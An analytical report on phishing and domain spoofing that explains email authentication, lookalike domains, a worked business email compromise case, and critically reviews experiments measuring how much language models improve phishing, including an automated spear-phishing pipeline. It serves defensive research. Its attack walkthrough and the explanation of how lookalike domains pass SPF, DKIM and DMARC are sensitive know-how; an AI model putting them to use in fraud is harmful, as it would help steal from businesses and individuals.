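# Phishing and domain spoofing with language models: how much assistants contribute to email fraud

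## How email fraud works and what counts as help from a model

Phishing is a form of fraud in which an attacker sends a message that poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank, an employer or a delivery company, to get the recipient to click a link, log in, pay or install something. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now write these emails, research the recipients and help build the websites the emails link to. Criminals did all of this before such models existed, so proof that they now use models does not show how much the models add, which depends on what the same criminals would have done without them.

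A small share of email fraud complaints accounts for most of the reported losses. Phishing and spoofing is the most common crime type in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It drew 191,561 complaints and about $216 million in reported losses, or roughly $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, drew only 24,768 complaints but about $3.05 billion in losses, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, so a phishing email that led to a large fraudulent transfer may be counted only as the transfer. The phishing category also includes text messages and phone calls.

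### Generic phishing, spear phishing and business email compromise

In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same message to many people. The attacker knows nothing about them, so the lure (the story the message tells) has to be one that fits almost anyone, such as a password about to expire or a parcel waiting at a depot. The attacker can accept a very low success rate because sending another hundred thousand emails costs almost nothing.

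Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient. A historian might get an invitation to a conference on the period she studies, apparently from someone she has met. The attacker spends more time on each message in the hope that it will be more likely to work.

Business email compromise often involves no link or malware. The email may contain only a polite request and a bank account number, so a filter that looks for dangerous links won't detect it. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* notice of September 2024 emphasizes that criminals frequently break into a real email account first, then use it to request transfers.

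These kinds overlap. Tailoring defines spear phishing, while a false role and a redirected payment define business email compromise, so an email to a bookkeeper that cites a real invoice can be both. The overlap matters when interpreting experiments, most of which report a click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. Click rate is a sensible measure for an email that leads to a fake login page, but it is of little use for a fraud with nothing to click.

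### One attack from start to finish

In an invented case, Alderpoint sells building materials and uses the domain alderpoint.example. (Nobody can register a name ending in .example, because the internet's standards bodies reserve that ending for illustrations.) Corran Homes, a small construction firm, buys from Alderpoint every month.

The criminal first chooses a target that pays large invoices by bank transfer and has few people to check them, such as Corran Homes. The criminal then researches the firm. Corran Homes' website names its bookkeeper, and a page of customer stories on Alderpoint's site names Corran Homes as a client. These details are enough to make an email about Alderpoint's invoices believable.

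The criminal then needs a sender identity, so they register alderpoint-billing.example, set up a mail server for it, and put a fake login page on the same domain. According to *PhishReplicant* (Koide, Fukushi and colleagues, 2023), criminals usually make such pages by copying the content of the real site. The message tells the bookkeeper that Alderpoint has moved its invoices to a new portal, where she can sign in with her work email account.

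Before delivering the message, her company's mail provider weighs, among other things, the sender's technical identity, the sending domain's past behavior, and the text and links. This message gets through. She clicks the link, sees a page she thinks she recognizes, and types her password. If Corran Homes requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, the criminal has to capture that too.

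The criminal uses the stolen login to read her email and finds a genuine Alderpoint invoice for $48,000, due on Friday. He then sends her a second email from alderpoint-billing.example, saying that the supplier has changed banks. She replies to ask whether the change applies to this invoice, gets a prompt and friendly answer, and pays.

The criminal still has to cash out before anyone recalls the transfer. The money lands in the account of a "money mule", a person who lets criminals use their bank account, and moves on within hours. According to CyberScoop, wire transfers made up most of the business email compromise in the FBI's figures for 2025. The FBI found that banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong were often an intermediate stop in 2023, and that a growing number of cases sent the money straight to accounts at payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges. Corran Homes learns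 of the fraud when the real Alderpoint asks why it hasn't been paid.

Many attacks have fewer steps. A phisher with no particular target may stop after stealing a password and sell it. A criminal who already knows that Corran Homes buys from Alderpoint could skip the fake login page and email Corran Homes new bank details while posing as Alderpoint.

### Faking the sender

The From line of an email has two parts, a display name and an address, and an attacker can fake it in three ways.

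The simplest way to impersonate a sender is to use a false display name. The attacker opens an ordinary webmail account and enters "Alderpoint Accounts" as the sender name. The address is unrelated to Alderpoint, but many phones hide it until the reader taps the name. The attacker can instead forge the exact domain, so that a message sent from somewhere else appears to come from billing@alderpoint.example. Or they can register a lookalike domain, which resembles the trusted one, and send from an address there.

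Fraudsters can forge an exact domain because email's basic design lets the sending machine put any domain in the sender fields. An email carries two sender addresses, much as a letter can have one address on the envelope and another on the letterhead. Mail servers use the envelope address, for instance to return undeliverable messages, while the recipient reads the address in the From line. Basic email doesn't require the two to match. Three technical standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, try to prevent this kind of forgery.

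*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes how SPF checks the domain on a message's envelope. The domain's owner uses DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send the domain's mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up this list and checks whether the sending machine is on it. SPF can also check the name the sending server gives for itself, but it does not check the From line.

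DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to a message. The signing domain keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key in DNS. The receiving server can use the public key to confirm that the domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) deliberately separates the signer from the author, so the domain in the signature need not match the From line either.

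DMARC ties the other two to the address people see. Under the current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, edited by Herr and Levine (2026), a message passes if the domain in its From line matches a domain verified by either SPF or DKIM. By default the match is loose, so mail.alderpoint.example counts as alderpoint.example, but a domain's owner can require identical names. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail, which can state no preference, ask receiving servers to treat them as suspicious, or ask servers to reject them. Servers take this policy into account but do not have to follow it. Under the standard, they must not reject a message solely because the owner requested it, since mailing lists often cause legitimate mail to fail the checks. Herr and Levine concede that receivers frequently do so anyway.

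Suppose the criminal forges billing@alderpoint.example from their own server. If they put their own domain on the envelope and sign with their own key, SPF and DKIM both pass for the criminal's domain. DMARC fails because neither domain matches the one in the From line. The handling of the message then depends partly on Alderpoint's DMARC policy. Domain owners often start with "no preference" while they watch reports of who sends mail in their name, and during that period a forged message may still reach the inbox.

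Now suppose the criminal sends from alderpoint-billing.example. They own this domain, so they can publish its list of servers, its key and its DMARC record. The envelope, the signature and the From line all match, and the message passes all three checks. The checks have worked as designed, because they establish whether a domain's owner authorized a message, and here the owner did. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address visually similar names or false display names, and that a pass does not make a message safe. An email with a false display name sent from a webmail account passes in much the same way, because the checks apply to the webmail company's own domain.

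SPF, DKIM and DMARC do not check whether a message is honest or well written, though DKIM can show that the signed text is unchanged. Better prose therefore cannot turn a DMARC failure into a pass. It can only affect filters that examine content and the person who reads the email.

### Types of lookalike domain

The part of a web or email address that someone has to register is near its right-hand end. In help.alderpoint.example, it is alderpoint.example, which Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) call the registrable domain in *ClaimMirage*. Whoever holds it can normally add anything to its left without permission, so only the right-hand end shows who controls the address.

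Attackers imitate the registrable domain in several ways:

- A misspelled name, or typosquatting: alderpiont.example, with two letters swapped.
- The brand name with an added word, or combosquatting: alderpoint-billing.example. The brand is spelled correctly, so careful proofreading does not help. The reader would have to know which domains Alderpoint really owns.
- A name with a similar character from another alphabet, or a homograph: aldеrpoint.example, where the first "e" is the Cyrillic letter and not the Latin one. On most screens the two look the same, but to a computer they are different characters and so different domains. Many browsers display names that mix alphabets in an encoded form that begins with "xn--", which spoils the disguise.

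Koide and colleagues also describe deceptive subdomains, in which the attacker puts the trusted name to the left of a domain they control. In alderpoint.example.parts-portal.test the registrable domain is parts-portal.test (.test is another reserved ending), but a narrow phone screen may show only the beginning. Attackers also combine these methods and produce such names in large numbers.

### What counts as uplift

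Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than they would have with the other tools available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies who used the company's Claude models, defines it similarly, as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it. "Without AI" has to be specified, because hardly any attacker starts with nothing. For email fraud, there are four main alternatives.

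Templates are messages that have worked before, which criminals reuse, copy from one another and sell. Phishing kits contain a ready-made imitation login page and the code to collect what victims type into it. Some sellers rent out kits by subscription, and in April 2025 the FBI published a list of domains linked to users of one such service, LabHost. Translation tools turn passable text in one language into passable text in another, usually for free. Hired writers produce fluent, native prose, but they charge for it and take time to deliver.

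The right comparison depends on the attacker and on whether the question concerns language models in general or one particular assistant. An intelligence service that employs native speakers gains little from fluent text itself, while a lone fraudster who writes poor English may gain a lot. If an attacker who is refused can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run out of its developer's sight, then the assistant that refused would have added little by helping, even if models as a whole add a lot.

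Evidence that a criminal used a model does not establish uplift. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails about a missed parcel, written from an old template, and 30 recipients give up their passwords. The next month the criminal has a model rewrite the message, sends it to 10,000 similar people, and again collects 30 passwords. An investigator who found the chat logs could truthfully report AI-generated phishing, even though the model produced no uplift in stolen passwords.

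The same criminal then targets people in Denmark but speaks no Danish. A free translation tool produces a stiff email that brings in 10 passwords. A hired Danish writer charges $100 and takes two days, and the resulting email brings in 30. A model writes an email that also brings in 30, but it takes less than a minute and costs almost nothing. The model therefore adds 20 passwords if the criminal would otherwise have used the translation tool. If he would have hired the writer, it adds no passwords but saves him about $100 and two days.

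Official statistics can have the same problem. In 2025, the FBI labeled 22,364 complaints "AI Related", which means only that the information in the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. Victims often cannot know how a criminal wrote an email. Even when they do know, the label is not based on a comparison with the same fraud carried out by other means.

Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. In email fraud, speed could mean how quickly an attacker goes from choosing a victim to sending the message. Scale could be the number of victims the attacker can handle at once, and depth could be how far the attacker gets with each one, for example from one password to a whole company's files. These are worth measuring separately because a count of clicks or passwords would not show a gain in speed, such as the one the model brought over the hired writer in the Danish case.

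### Where a model could enter the attack

A language model could do some work at every stage of the Corran Homes fraud. The last column of the table below lists what attackers can use instead, because measuring uplift requires comparing the model with those alternatives.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | What a language model could do | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People or firms worth attacking | Sort public information into a list | Business directories, purchased address lists |
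| Research | The target's role, contacts and current business | Search the web and summarize the results | Search engines, social media, patience |
| Sender identity and domain | A plausible name, a mail server, a fake page | Suggest names, write page code and server settings | Name-generating scripts, phishing kits |
| Message | A believable lure in the right language | Draft, translate and tailor the text | Templates, translation tools, hired writers |
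| Delivery | A way past the filters | Vary the wording from one email to the next | Scripts that swap words, hijacked accounts |
| Click or reply | A victim who keeps going | Answer the victim's questions | The criminal's own typing, hired staff |
| Stolen login or payment | Something valuable in the account | Read a stolen mailbox and pick out invoices | Keyword searches, reading by hand |
| Cashing out | Accounts to receive and move the money | Draft messages to recruit money mules | Existing mule networks, cryptocurrency exchanges |

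Some attackers already use models at several of these stages. Anthropic describes Russian espionage operators who had Claude build target lists, register domains and set up the servers that sent their phishing emails. But help matters most at the stage that was holding the attacker back. For example, a criminal with no account to receive stolen money gains little from a better email. The message is the easiest stage to study, because researchers can send harmless test emails to consenting organizations and count how many people click.

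## Experiments with generic phishing emails

Researchers can directly measure what a model adds to a phishing email by having a model and a person each write one, sending the two emails to similar groups of people, and counting how many fall for each. Researchers ran most of these experiments in 2023 and 2024 with ChatGPT or GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind it at the time. Much stronger models have since replaced both. In each experiment, every recipient of an email got the same text, with at most a name filled in.

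### Four versions of a gift card offer

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, which had only 112 participants. The researchers recruited them through flyers and university mailing lists, split them at random into four groups, and sent each group a different email about a Starbucks gift. The control group got an existing scam email, similar to the templates criminals reuse. GPT-4 wrote the second email. The researchers wrote the third by hand, using a set of rules called the V-Triad, and produced the fourth by combining GPT-4 with those rules.

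Arun Vishwanath, one of the researchers, developed the V-Triad from real phishing emails. Its three parts are credibility, compatibility and customizability. An email is credible if it looks genuine, for example because it carries a familiar logo. It is compatible if it makes sense for the recipient to get it. A link to next semester's schedule, for example, would work only on students at the right university. Customizability, despite the name, is about whether the email works as the recipient expects, with an unsubscribe link in the usual place and a login prompt that looks normal.

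The researchers calculated two click rates for each email:

| Email | Share of the whole group that clicked | Share of active participants who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad, written by hand | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

Only 77 of the 112 participants answered a follow-up message, even though it offered them their reward for taking part. The others may not have been reading their email, so the second column leaves out anyone who neither clicked nor answered. The figures in that column are probably too high, because it excludes people who spotted the scam and then ignored the follow-up but includes everyone who clicked. The two figures for the combined email are so far apart because the second excludes nearly half of that group.

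Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* reports the results of this experiment as single figures: 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the combination. These are the midpoints of the ranges above, so they look more precise than the data allow.

With about 28 people in each group, GPT-4's lead over the old scam email comes to roughly three people, which could easily be chance. The V-Triad's lead over GPT-4 comes to about eleven people and is less likely to be chance. But authorship wasn't the only difference between those two emails. The one written by people had a logo and mentioned the recipients' university, unlike GPT-4's. A small change to the instructions was enough to make the combined version mention the university.

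The click rates are weak evidence of how well such emails would work in real attacks. The participants had signed up for a study and expected marketing emails tailored to them, and anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later. Every email had a footer saying that it was part of a study and did not come from Starbucks, though only one participant mentioned the footer afterwards. Heiding and colleagues argue that the comparison between the four groups still holds because these conditions applied to all of them.

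### A model against a professional writer

*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment at a public university with about 9,000 employees. The researchers worked with the university's security team, which already sent staff fake phishing emails every month. They studied lateral phishing, in which the email comes from an account inside the victim's own organization, usually one the criminal has hijacked. Despite the paper's title, the emails were fixed templates, so this report counts them as generic phishing.

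The first version of the paper covers exercises over 11 months and compares two human-written lures with two written by a model. In each pair, one email was a request from the recipient's supervisor and the other was an internal announcement. The announcements had different subjects. The human-written one concerned a human resources matter, and the model's concerned changes to campus dining. The percentages below are shares of all recipients.

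| Author and lure | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, supervisor's request | 4,539 | 63% | 37% | 7.7% |
| Model, supervisor's request | 6,070 | 57% | 23% | 10.0% |
| Human, human resources | 4,317 | 56% | 15% | 6.8% |
| Model, campus dining | 2,925 | 34% | 4% | 0.2% |
| All human-written | 8,856 | 60% | 27% | 7.3% |
| All model-written | 8,995 | 50% | 17% | 6.8% |

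The human-written emails got far more clicks, and with this many recipients chance cannot explain the gap. The overall difference in data entered, 7.3% against 6.8%, could be due to chance. A standard test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.2, so if the two sets of emails worked equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

For the supervisor's request, more people clicked on the human's email, but more entered data after the model's, and both differences are too large to put down to chance. About one in five of those who clicked on the human's version went on to enter data, compared with more than two in five for the model's. Which email was more effective therefore depends on whether success is measured by clicks or by stolen logins.

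The two sets of emails went out at different times, so it is hard to attribute either result to whether a human or a model wrote them. The human-written emails went out first, and everyone who entered data had to take phishing training before the model's emails arrived. Staff may also have become busier or more wary in general.

The final version of the paper, published in 2025, describes a better-matched comparison with 9,129 employees. A communications professional and GPT-4 received identical instructions for three lures: a supervisor's request about professional development, an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, and a remote job offer from an unknown colleague. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalization, but left the writing style unchanged. The emails bypassed the university's spam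 filters.

Galiopoulos and colleagues concluded that the model's emails worked as well as the professional's, and in some cases better. They mark the difference in clicks across all three lures as statistically significant, but their test statistic (t = −1.84) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A difference this hard to detect among 9,000 people is unlikely to matter much to an attacker.

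### Other trials in organizations

A social engineering specialist at IBM had ChatGPT write a phishing email for healthcare workers and sent it to more than 800 employees. ChatGPT also listed the workers' main concerns, suggested persuasion techniques and chose to impersonate an internal human resources manager. Three organizations had agreed to take part, but two withdrew after seeing the model's email and the human-written one it was to be compared with, because they expected too many of their staff to fall for them. *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, the journal version of a study by Heiding and colleagues, reports that the model did well in IBM's test and the human experts did slightly better.

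Two trials from 2025 had more recipients than the university experiment. In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested model-written emails and "quishing" emails, which carry a QR code, against organizations. In a master's thesis at Marquette University, Nathan Sniegowski tested models that were fine-tuned, or given extra training, for the task. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) lists 36,699 participants for the Weinz trial and 23,743 for Sniegowski's. According to that study, click rates in the Weinz trial passed 30%, particularly at smaller companies, and the model's emails beat traditional phishing in some cases. Sniegowski found that fine-tuned models often produced more credible emails, which Czybik and colleagues attribute to relevance to the recipient's situation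 as well as polish.

A click rate above 30% does not show what the model contributed, since the human-written supervisor's request at the university reached 37%. The phrase "in some cases" also allows that the traditional email did as well or better in others. Czybik and colleagues found almost no difference in the generic part of their experiment. Of the delivered emails, 3.7% of those written by GPT-4o and 4.1% of those written by people led to a click, though the two emails used different lures.

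### The lure matters more than the author

In the first set of results from the university, changing the lure had a larger effect than changing the author. With the same lure (the supervisor's request), the two authors' click rates differed by a factor of 1.6 and the shares of people entering data by a factor of 1.3, with each author ahead on one measure. When the model wrote both emails, switching the lure from the supervisor's request to campus dining reduced clicks by a factor of almost six and the share of people entering data nearly fiftyfold, from 10.0% to 0.2%.

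The same pattern is even sharper among the 646 people who had already fallen for a human-written email and had since received training. Of the 430 who then got the model's supervisor email, 97 entered data again, more than one in five. The dining email was fluent but its subject was dull, and none of the 216 people who got it clicked, even though they were among the most susceptible employees at the university.

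Adding the recipient's name made little difference by comparison. The model's supervisor email had two versions, one greeting the recipient by name and one greeting the whole team. The version with the name drew fewer clicks (20% compared with 26%), and about the same share of people entered data after each version.

A lure combines several features, so these results do not show which one made it effective. The dining email differed from the supervisor's request in its apparent sender, its urgency and how much it concerned the reader. In a questionnaire, employees who entered data in the later trial gave the sender's identity, the message's relevance and its urgency as their main reasons, all of which an attacker can choose before the text is written.

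Similar phishing emails can get noticeably different click rates. In 2024, the university where Czybik and colleagues later ran their experiment sent out two fake password emails as training. Recipients clicked in 5.3% of the delivered emails about Outlook and 7.0% of those about the meeting service Webex. This gap is several times larger than the one between GPT-4o and the human author in the later experiment. The audience may explain some of the difference between the training emails, because the Outlook email went to academic staff and the Webex email to other employees.

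The comparison between author and lure above is also uncertain because it rests on a handful of emails at a single university, and organizations differ. An eclipse email works only where people expect an eclipse, and a job offer is tempting to the many student workers at a university. Pohlmann, Urban and Große-Kampmann (2025) criticize earlier large studies for covering only one or two organizations. In *Different Seas Different Phishes*, they analyze more than 68,000 emails delivered at 36 organizations over three years.

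### How much fluent writing adds

The results of the two main experiments seem to conflict on whether people write better phishing emails than GPT-4. Human experts easily outperformed GPT-4 in the gift card experiment, but the professional and the model did about equally well in the later university trial. The most likely explanation is that the experts in the first experiment chose details such as the logo and the name of the university, while the professional in the later trial worked from a fixed brief. The researchers then removed most of the remaining differences in content. Once the human and model emails had the same sender, subject and urgency, the quality of the prose made little difference.

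This suggests that models in 2023 and 2024 already wrote well enough for generic phishing. Newer models may write better, but that would improve the results little if a professional's writing brought no clear advantage. A newer model could help more by choosing a better lure, as ChatGPT tried to do for IBM.

Attackers who write poor English stand to gain the most from a model's prose, but none of these experiments measured that gain directly, because none had the same weak writer do the task with and without a model. The closest comparison, between GPT-4's email and the old scam email in the gift card experiment, rests on those three extra clicks.

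The large numbers of recipients can also make the results seem more certain than they are. Nine thousand people are enough to show that one email works better than another, but showing that models write better or worse phishing emails than people in general would require many emails from each kind of author, because a single weak idea, like the dining announcement, can lower an author's whole average. The gift card experiment had one email per group, and the later university trial had one per author for each lure.

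The experiments also do not cover every way in which fluent text might help. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in small batches from a Gmail account with a long record of normal use, to keep them out of spam folders, and the university deliberately let its test emails through. Neither experiment could therefore test whether a model's text gets past filters more often than a template does. Both also relied on a link, so they provide little evidence about business email compromise.

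## Experiments with emails tailored to the recipient

A model that can search the web could choose a different lure for each recipient. Tailoring worked long before language models existed. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites earlier research in which information from social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. But someone had to research each target and write each email by hand, which limited how many people an attacker could reach. A model therefore helps an attacker if it can take over that work and keep most of the benefit of tailoring.

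### A tool that researches its targets

Some of the researchers behind the gift card experiment later built a tool that automates most of a spear phishing campaign. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested it on 101 people in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). They first released the results as a preprint in 2024, and the models they used date from that year.

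The tool starts with a person's name, university or employer, and field of work. GPT-4o searches the web for that person, usually reads two to five pages, and compiles a profile that can include current projects, interests and collaborators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then writes an email based on the profile. The tool sends the email with a link unique to the recipient, so it can record who clicks.

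The researchers recruited participants at universities, as in the gift card experiment, and offered each $5 as a gift card or a donation to charity. Participants stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, and the tool used these answers to find the right person even if the name was common. As before, participants expected targeted marketing emails, and the researchers did not mention phishing or click tracking.

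The researchers then split the participants at random into four groups. The control group got an existing spam email about a research workshop, which the researchers had toned down until the email services they tested accepted it. Human experts wrote the email for another group. The other two groups got emails from the tool. One group got them exactly as the model wrote them, and the other got them after two of the researchers had checked them and made any corrections they saw fit. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each click rate.

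| Email | Clicked | Click rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing spam email | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Model alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Model with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The model's emails clearly had a higher click rate than the spam email, but the size of the difference is far less certain because the control group had only three clicks. By a standard calculation, the true ratio between the two click rates could be anywhere from about 1.5 to about 14.

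The tie between the model and the experts is also uncertain, because the researchers chose the number of participants to detect large differences. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. In the group with human corrections, the researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only a few words, and the group produced the same number of clicks as the one without corrections.

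The experts also wrote a single email for everyone, changing only the recipient's name. In it, a researcher at a top university invited the recipient to join a cross-disciplinary project with an application deadline and a limited number of places. It worked because everyone in the group studied or worked at a university, and Heiding and colleagues expect it to do badly with a more mixed audience. By this report's definitions, it is closer to generic phishing with a well-chosen lure than to spear phishing.

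The experiment is therefore weak evidence that tailoring emails to individuals makes them more effective. The model's emails differed from the spam email in almost every respect, and a single lure suited to the whole group worked just as well. But participants' explanations suggest that the personal details had some effect. About 40% of those in the two model groups said personalization made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

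In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally covered the last 25 words of the message as well as the intended phrase, which further complicates the comparison. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as planned. The difference could be chance, but if the mistake attracted clicks, the 54% click rate overstates how effective the experts' intended email was.

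Heiding and colleagues also report that 88% of the tool's profiles were accurate, meaning that they described the right person and contained enough information. The researchers scored the profiles themselves. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. These percentages cover at most 51 people, all of whom had told the researchers where they studied or worked. The researchers compare the 88% with 25% from 2023, but the 25% is the share of emails whose text needed no changes. That share was 71% in 2024.

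### The origin of the 54% figure

The result reached a much wider audience through Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*. In its headline statistics, Microsoft gives click rates of 54% for "AI-automated" phishing emails and 12% for standard attempts, and presents the difference as a 4.5-fold increase. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, the report also says AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

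Heiding and colleagues give the same three figures and also use the term "AI-automated". Their preprint appeared within the period the report covers, which was July 2024 to June 2025 according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). Their study is therefore very probably the source.

If so, the 54% comes from 14 clicks among 26 volunteers. A reader could easily mistake it for something Microsoft measured in its customers' email, particularly since the same panel includes a statistic based on 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts. In the volunteer experiment, the email by human experts also reached 54%, and the 12% came from an old spam email. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* nevertheless presents the comparison as one between AI and human phishing.

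### A field experiment with 7,741 employees

Czybik and colleagues tested tailored emails on a far larger group, the employees of TU Braunschweig, a German technical university. They ran the experiment as part of the university's regular phishing training. Employees could not opt out, and the researchers recorded clicks anonymously.

The imagined attacker has only a list of email addresses. Software enters each address in a search engine and downloads the first five results. A small model extracts the information about the person, and a larger one combines it into a profile. Another model chooses the most suitable sender from a list of invented people, such as a conference organizer or someone who runs a training program, and a fine-tuned version of that model writes the email. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content.

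The researchers used only open-weight models and ran them on their own hardware, both to mimic an attacker who wants to avoid detection by a provider and to meet the university's privacy requirements. The largest had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models were more capable.

A search for their addresses turned up information on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. The other 3,731 each got one of two generic emails, because there was no information to tailor an email with. From the 4,010, the researchers picked 100 people at random to receive tailored emails written by a person. They sorted the rest by profile length into three groups of about 1,300 and randomly chose 200 people in each group to get a generic email for comparison. The remaining 3,310 received emails tailored by the models.

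A senior phishing researcher wrote the 100 emails by hand, using the same information and list of senders as the models. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. For the generic emails, GPT-4o wrote an invitation to a survey about communication at the university, and the human-written text was a password message about a file-sharing service, adapted from earlier training exercises.

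A week before the first phishing email, every employee got a message that announced the training, linked to advice on spotting phishing and told them to delete suspicious emails. The researchers had their mail server exempted from the university's spam filter so that filtering would not affect the comparison.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by the models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
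| Tailored by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report the models' click rate as 10.0% of emails sent. They report the other three rates in their paper as shares of emails delivered, and on that basis the models' click rate is 10.4%.

### Whether tailoring triples the click rate

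Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by language models multiplies the click rate of generic phishing by 2.74. That number matches a comparison of all tailored emails, including the 99 that a person wrote, with all generic ones (click rates of 10.8% and 3.9% of delivered emails). Without the human-written emails, the factor is 2.6.

A more serious problem is that the tailored and generic emails went to different kinds of people. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, but about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had none. These people clicked less often. Some of them may hardly use their university accounts, which would also fit the higher share of emails to them that failed to arrive.

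The 600 people the researchers had set aside allow a fairer comparison because they had profiles but got a generic email. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails.

| Recipients | Tailored by the models | Generic, GPT-4o | Generic, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium profile | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Long profile | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All with a profile | 10.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
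| No public information | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with a profile, 5.9% clicked on one of the generic emails and 10.4% on a tailored one, so tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. The plausible range is roughly 1.25 to 2.5, which means the benefit is probably real but a factor of 2.74 is outside the range. Compared with GPT-4o's generic email alone, the factor is only 1.5, and that difference is just short of statistical significance (p is about 0.06).

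The benefit also depended on the length of the recipient's profile. Tailoring roughly doubled the click rate for people with short or medium profiles, from 6.0% to 12.4%, but made almost no difference for people with long profiles. Each click rate for generic emails in the first three rows is based on fewer than 100 emails and between three and seven clicks, so one click changes it by about one percentage point. For long profiles, the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a doubling of the click rate.

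An attacker can still gain a lot from multiplying success by 1.8, especially at the roughly three cents per email that Czybik and colleagues estimate. But their claim that an attacker could multiply success by 2.74 among people with public information does not hold, because most of the clicks on generic emails used to calculate that number came from people without such information.

### Why more information did not help

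Surprisingly, the models did worst with the people they had the most information about. Czybik and colleagues examined the texts to find out why. When a search turned up little, the profile stayed close to the wording of its sources and the email focused on the few known facts. When there was more material, the models paraphrased more and strayed from the original topics. The researchers conclude that these emails lost the concrete details that make a tailored message convincing.

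Their measurements support the first half of this account better than the second. Long profiles shared clearly fewer words with their source web pages than short profiles did, but the emails differed little. A typical email contained 17% of the words in a long profile or 18% of the words in a short one. Since long profiles have more words, the emails based on them probably reused at least as many words in total. In 70% of the emails based on long profiles, the most frequent words hardly overlapped with those of the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles. These differences between the emails seem too small to explain why the click rate halved.

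The recipients may be part of the explanation. At a university, people with a lot of information online are likely to include established academics, who get many invitations to conferences and requests to collaborate. The models mostly wrote emails of this kind. People with long profiles were about as likely as others to click on a generic email, so they do not seem warier of phishing in general. But they may have been quicker to delete another invitation.

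Mistakes in the profiles are another possible cause. The researchers found that some profiles mixed up people with similar names, and longer profiles contain more details that could be wrong. The hand-written emails might have helped separate these explanations, since the person who wrote them had the same information. But Czybik and colleagues do not break down the 24 clicks by profile length, and with only 99 emails the results would have been imprecise.

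### How real attacks might differ

Czybik and colleagues call their click rate a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Their software used small models and only the first five search results. In a brief trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. The employees also had regular phishing training and had just received a warning. In an earlier experiment by Baillon and colleagues, which they cite, people who got no warning clicked more.

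The argument about the models is plausible, since a better model would probably write better emails from the same information. The argument about the warning applies to the absolute click rates but not necessarily to the benefit of tailoring, because the recipients of generic emails got the same warning. An employee watching for fake password messages might be less prepared for a friendly note about her research, in which case the warning would have made tailoring look more effective than it usually is.

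Other features of the experiment may have made its emails more successful than real attacks would be. The researchers prepared a list of senders suited to a university, where many staff have public web pages and an email from a stranger about a conference is unremarkable. The models would have less information about employees who appear online only as names on a company's contact page. Czybik and colleagues caution that the rates may not apply to other organizations.

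The exemption from the spam filter may have made little difference, because in a separate check the university's filter and security system flagged just one of 3,949 emails. Heiding and colleagues had no such exemption. During their preparations, email providers blocked several old phishing emails because of their content, but filters blocked none of the model-written ones. These observations suggest that model-written text can pass filters that stop well-known spam. Neither study tested whether it does so more easily than a new email written by a person.

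### Studies that ask people to rate emails

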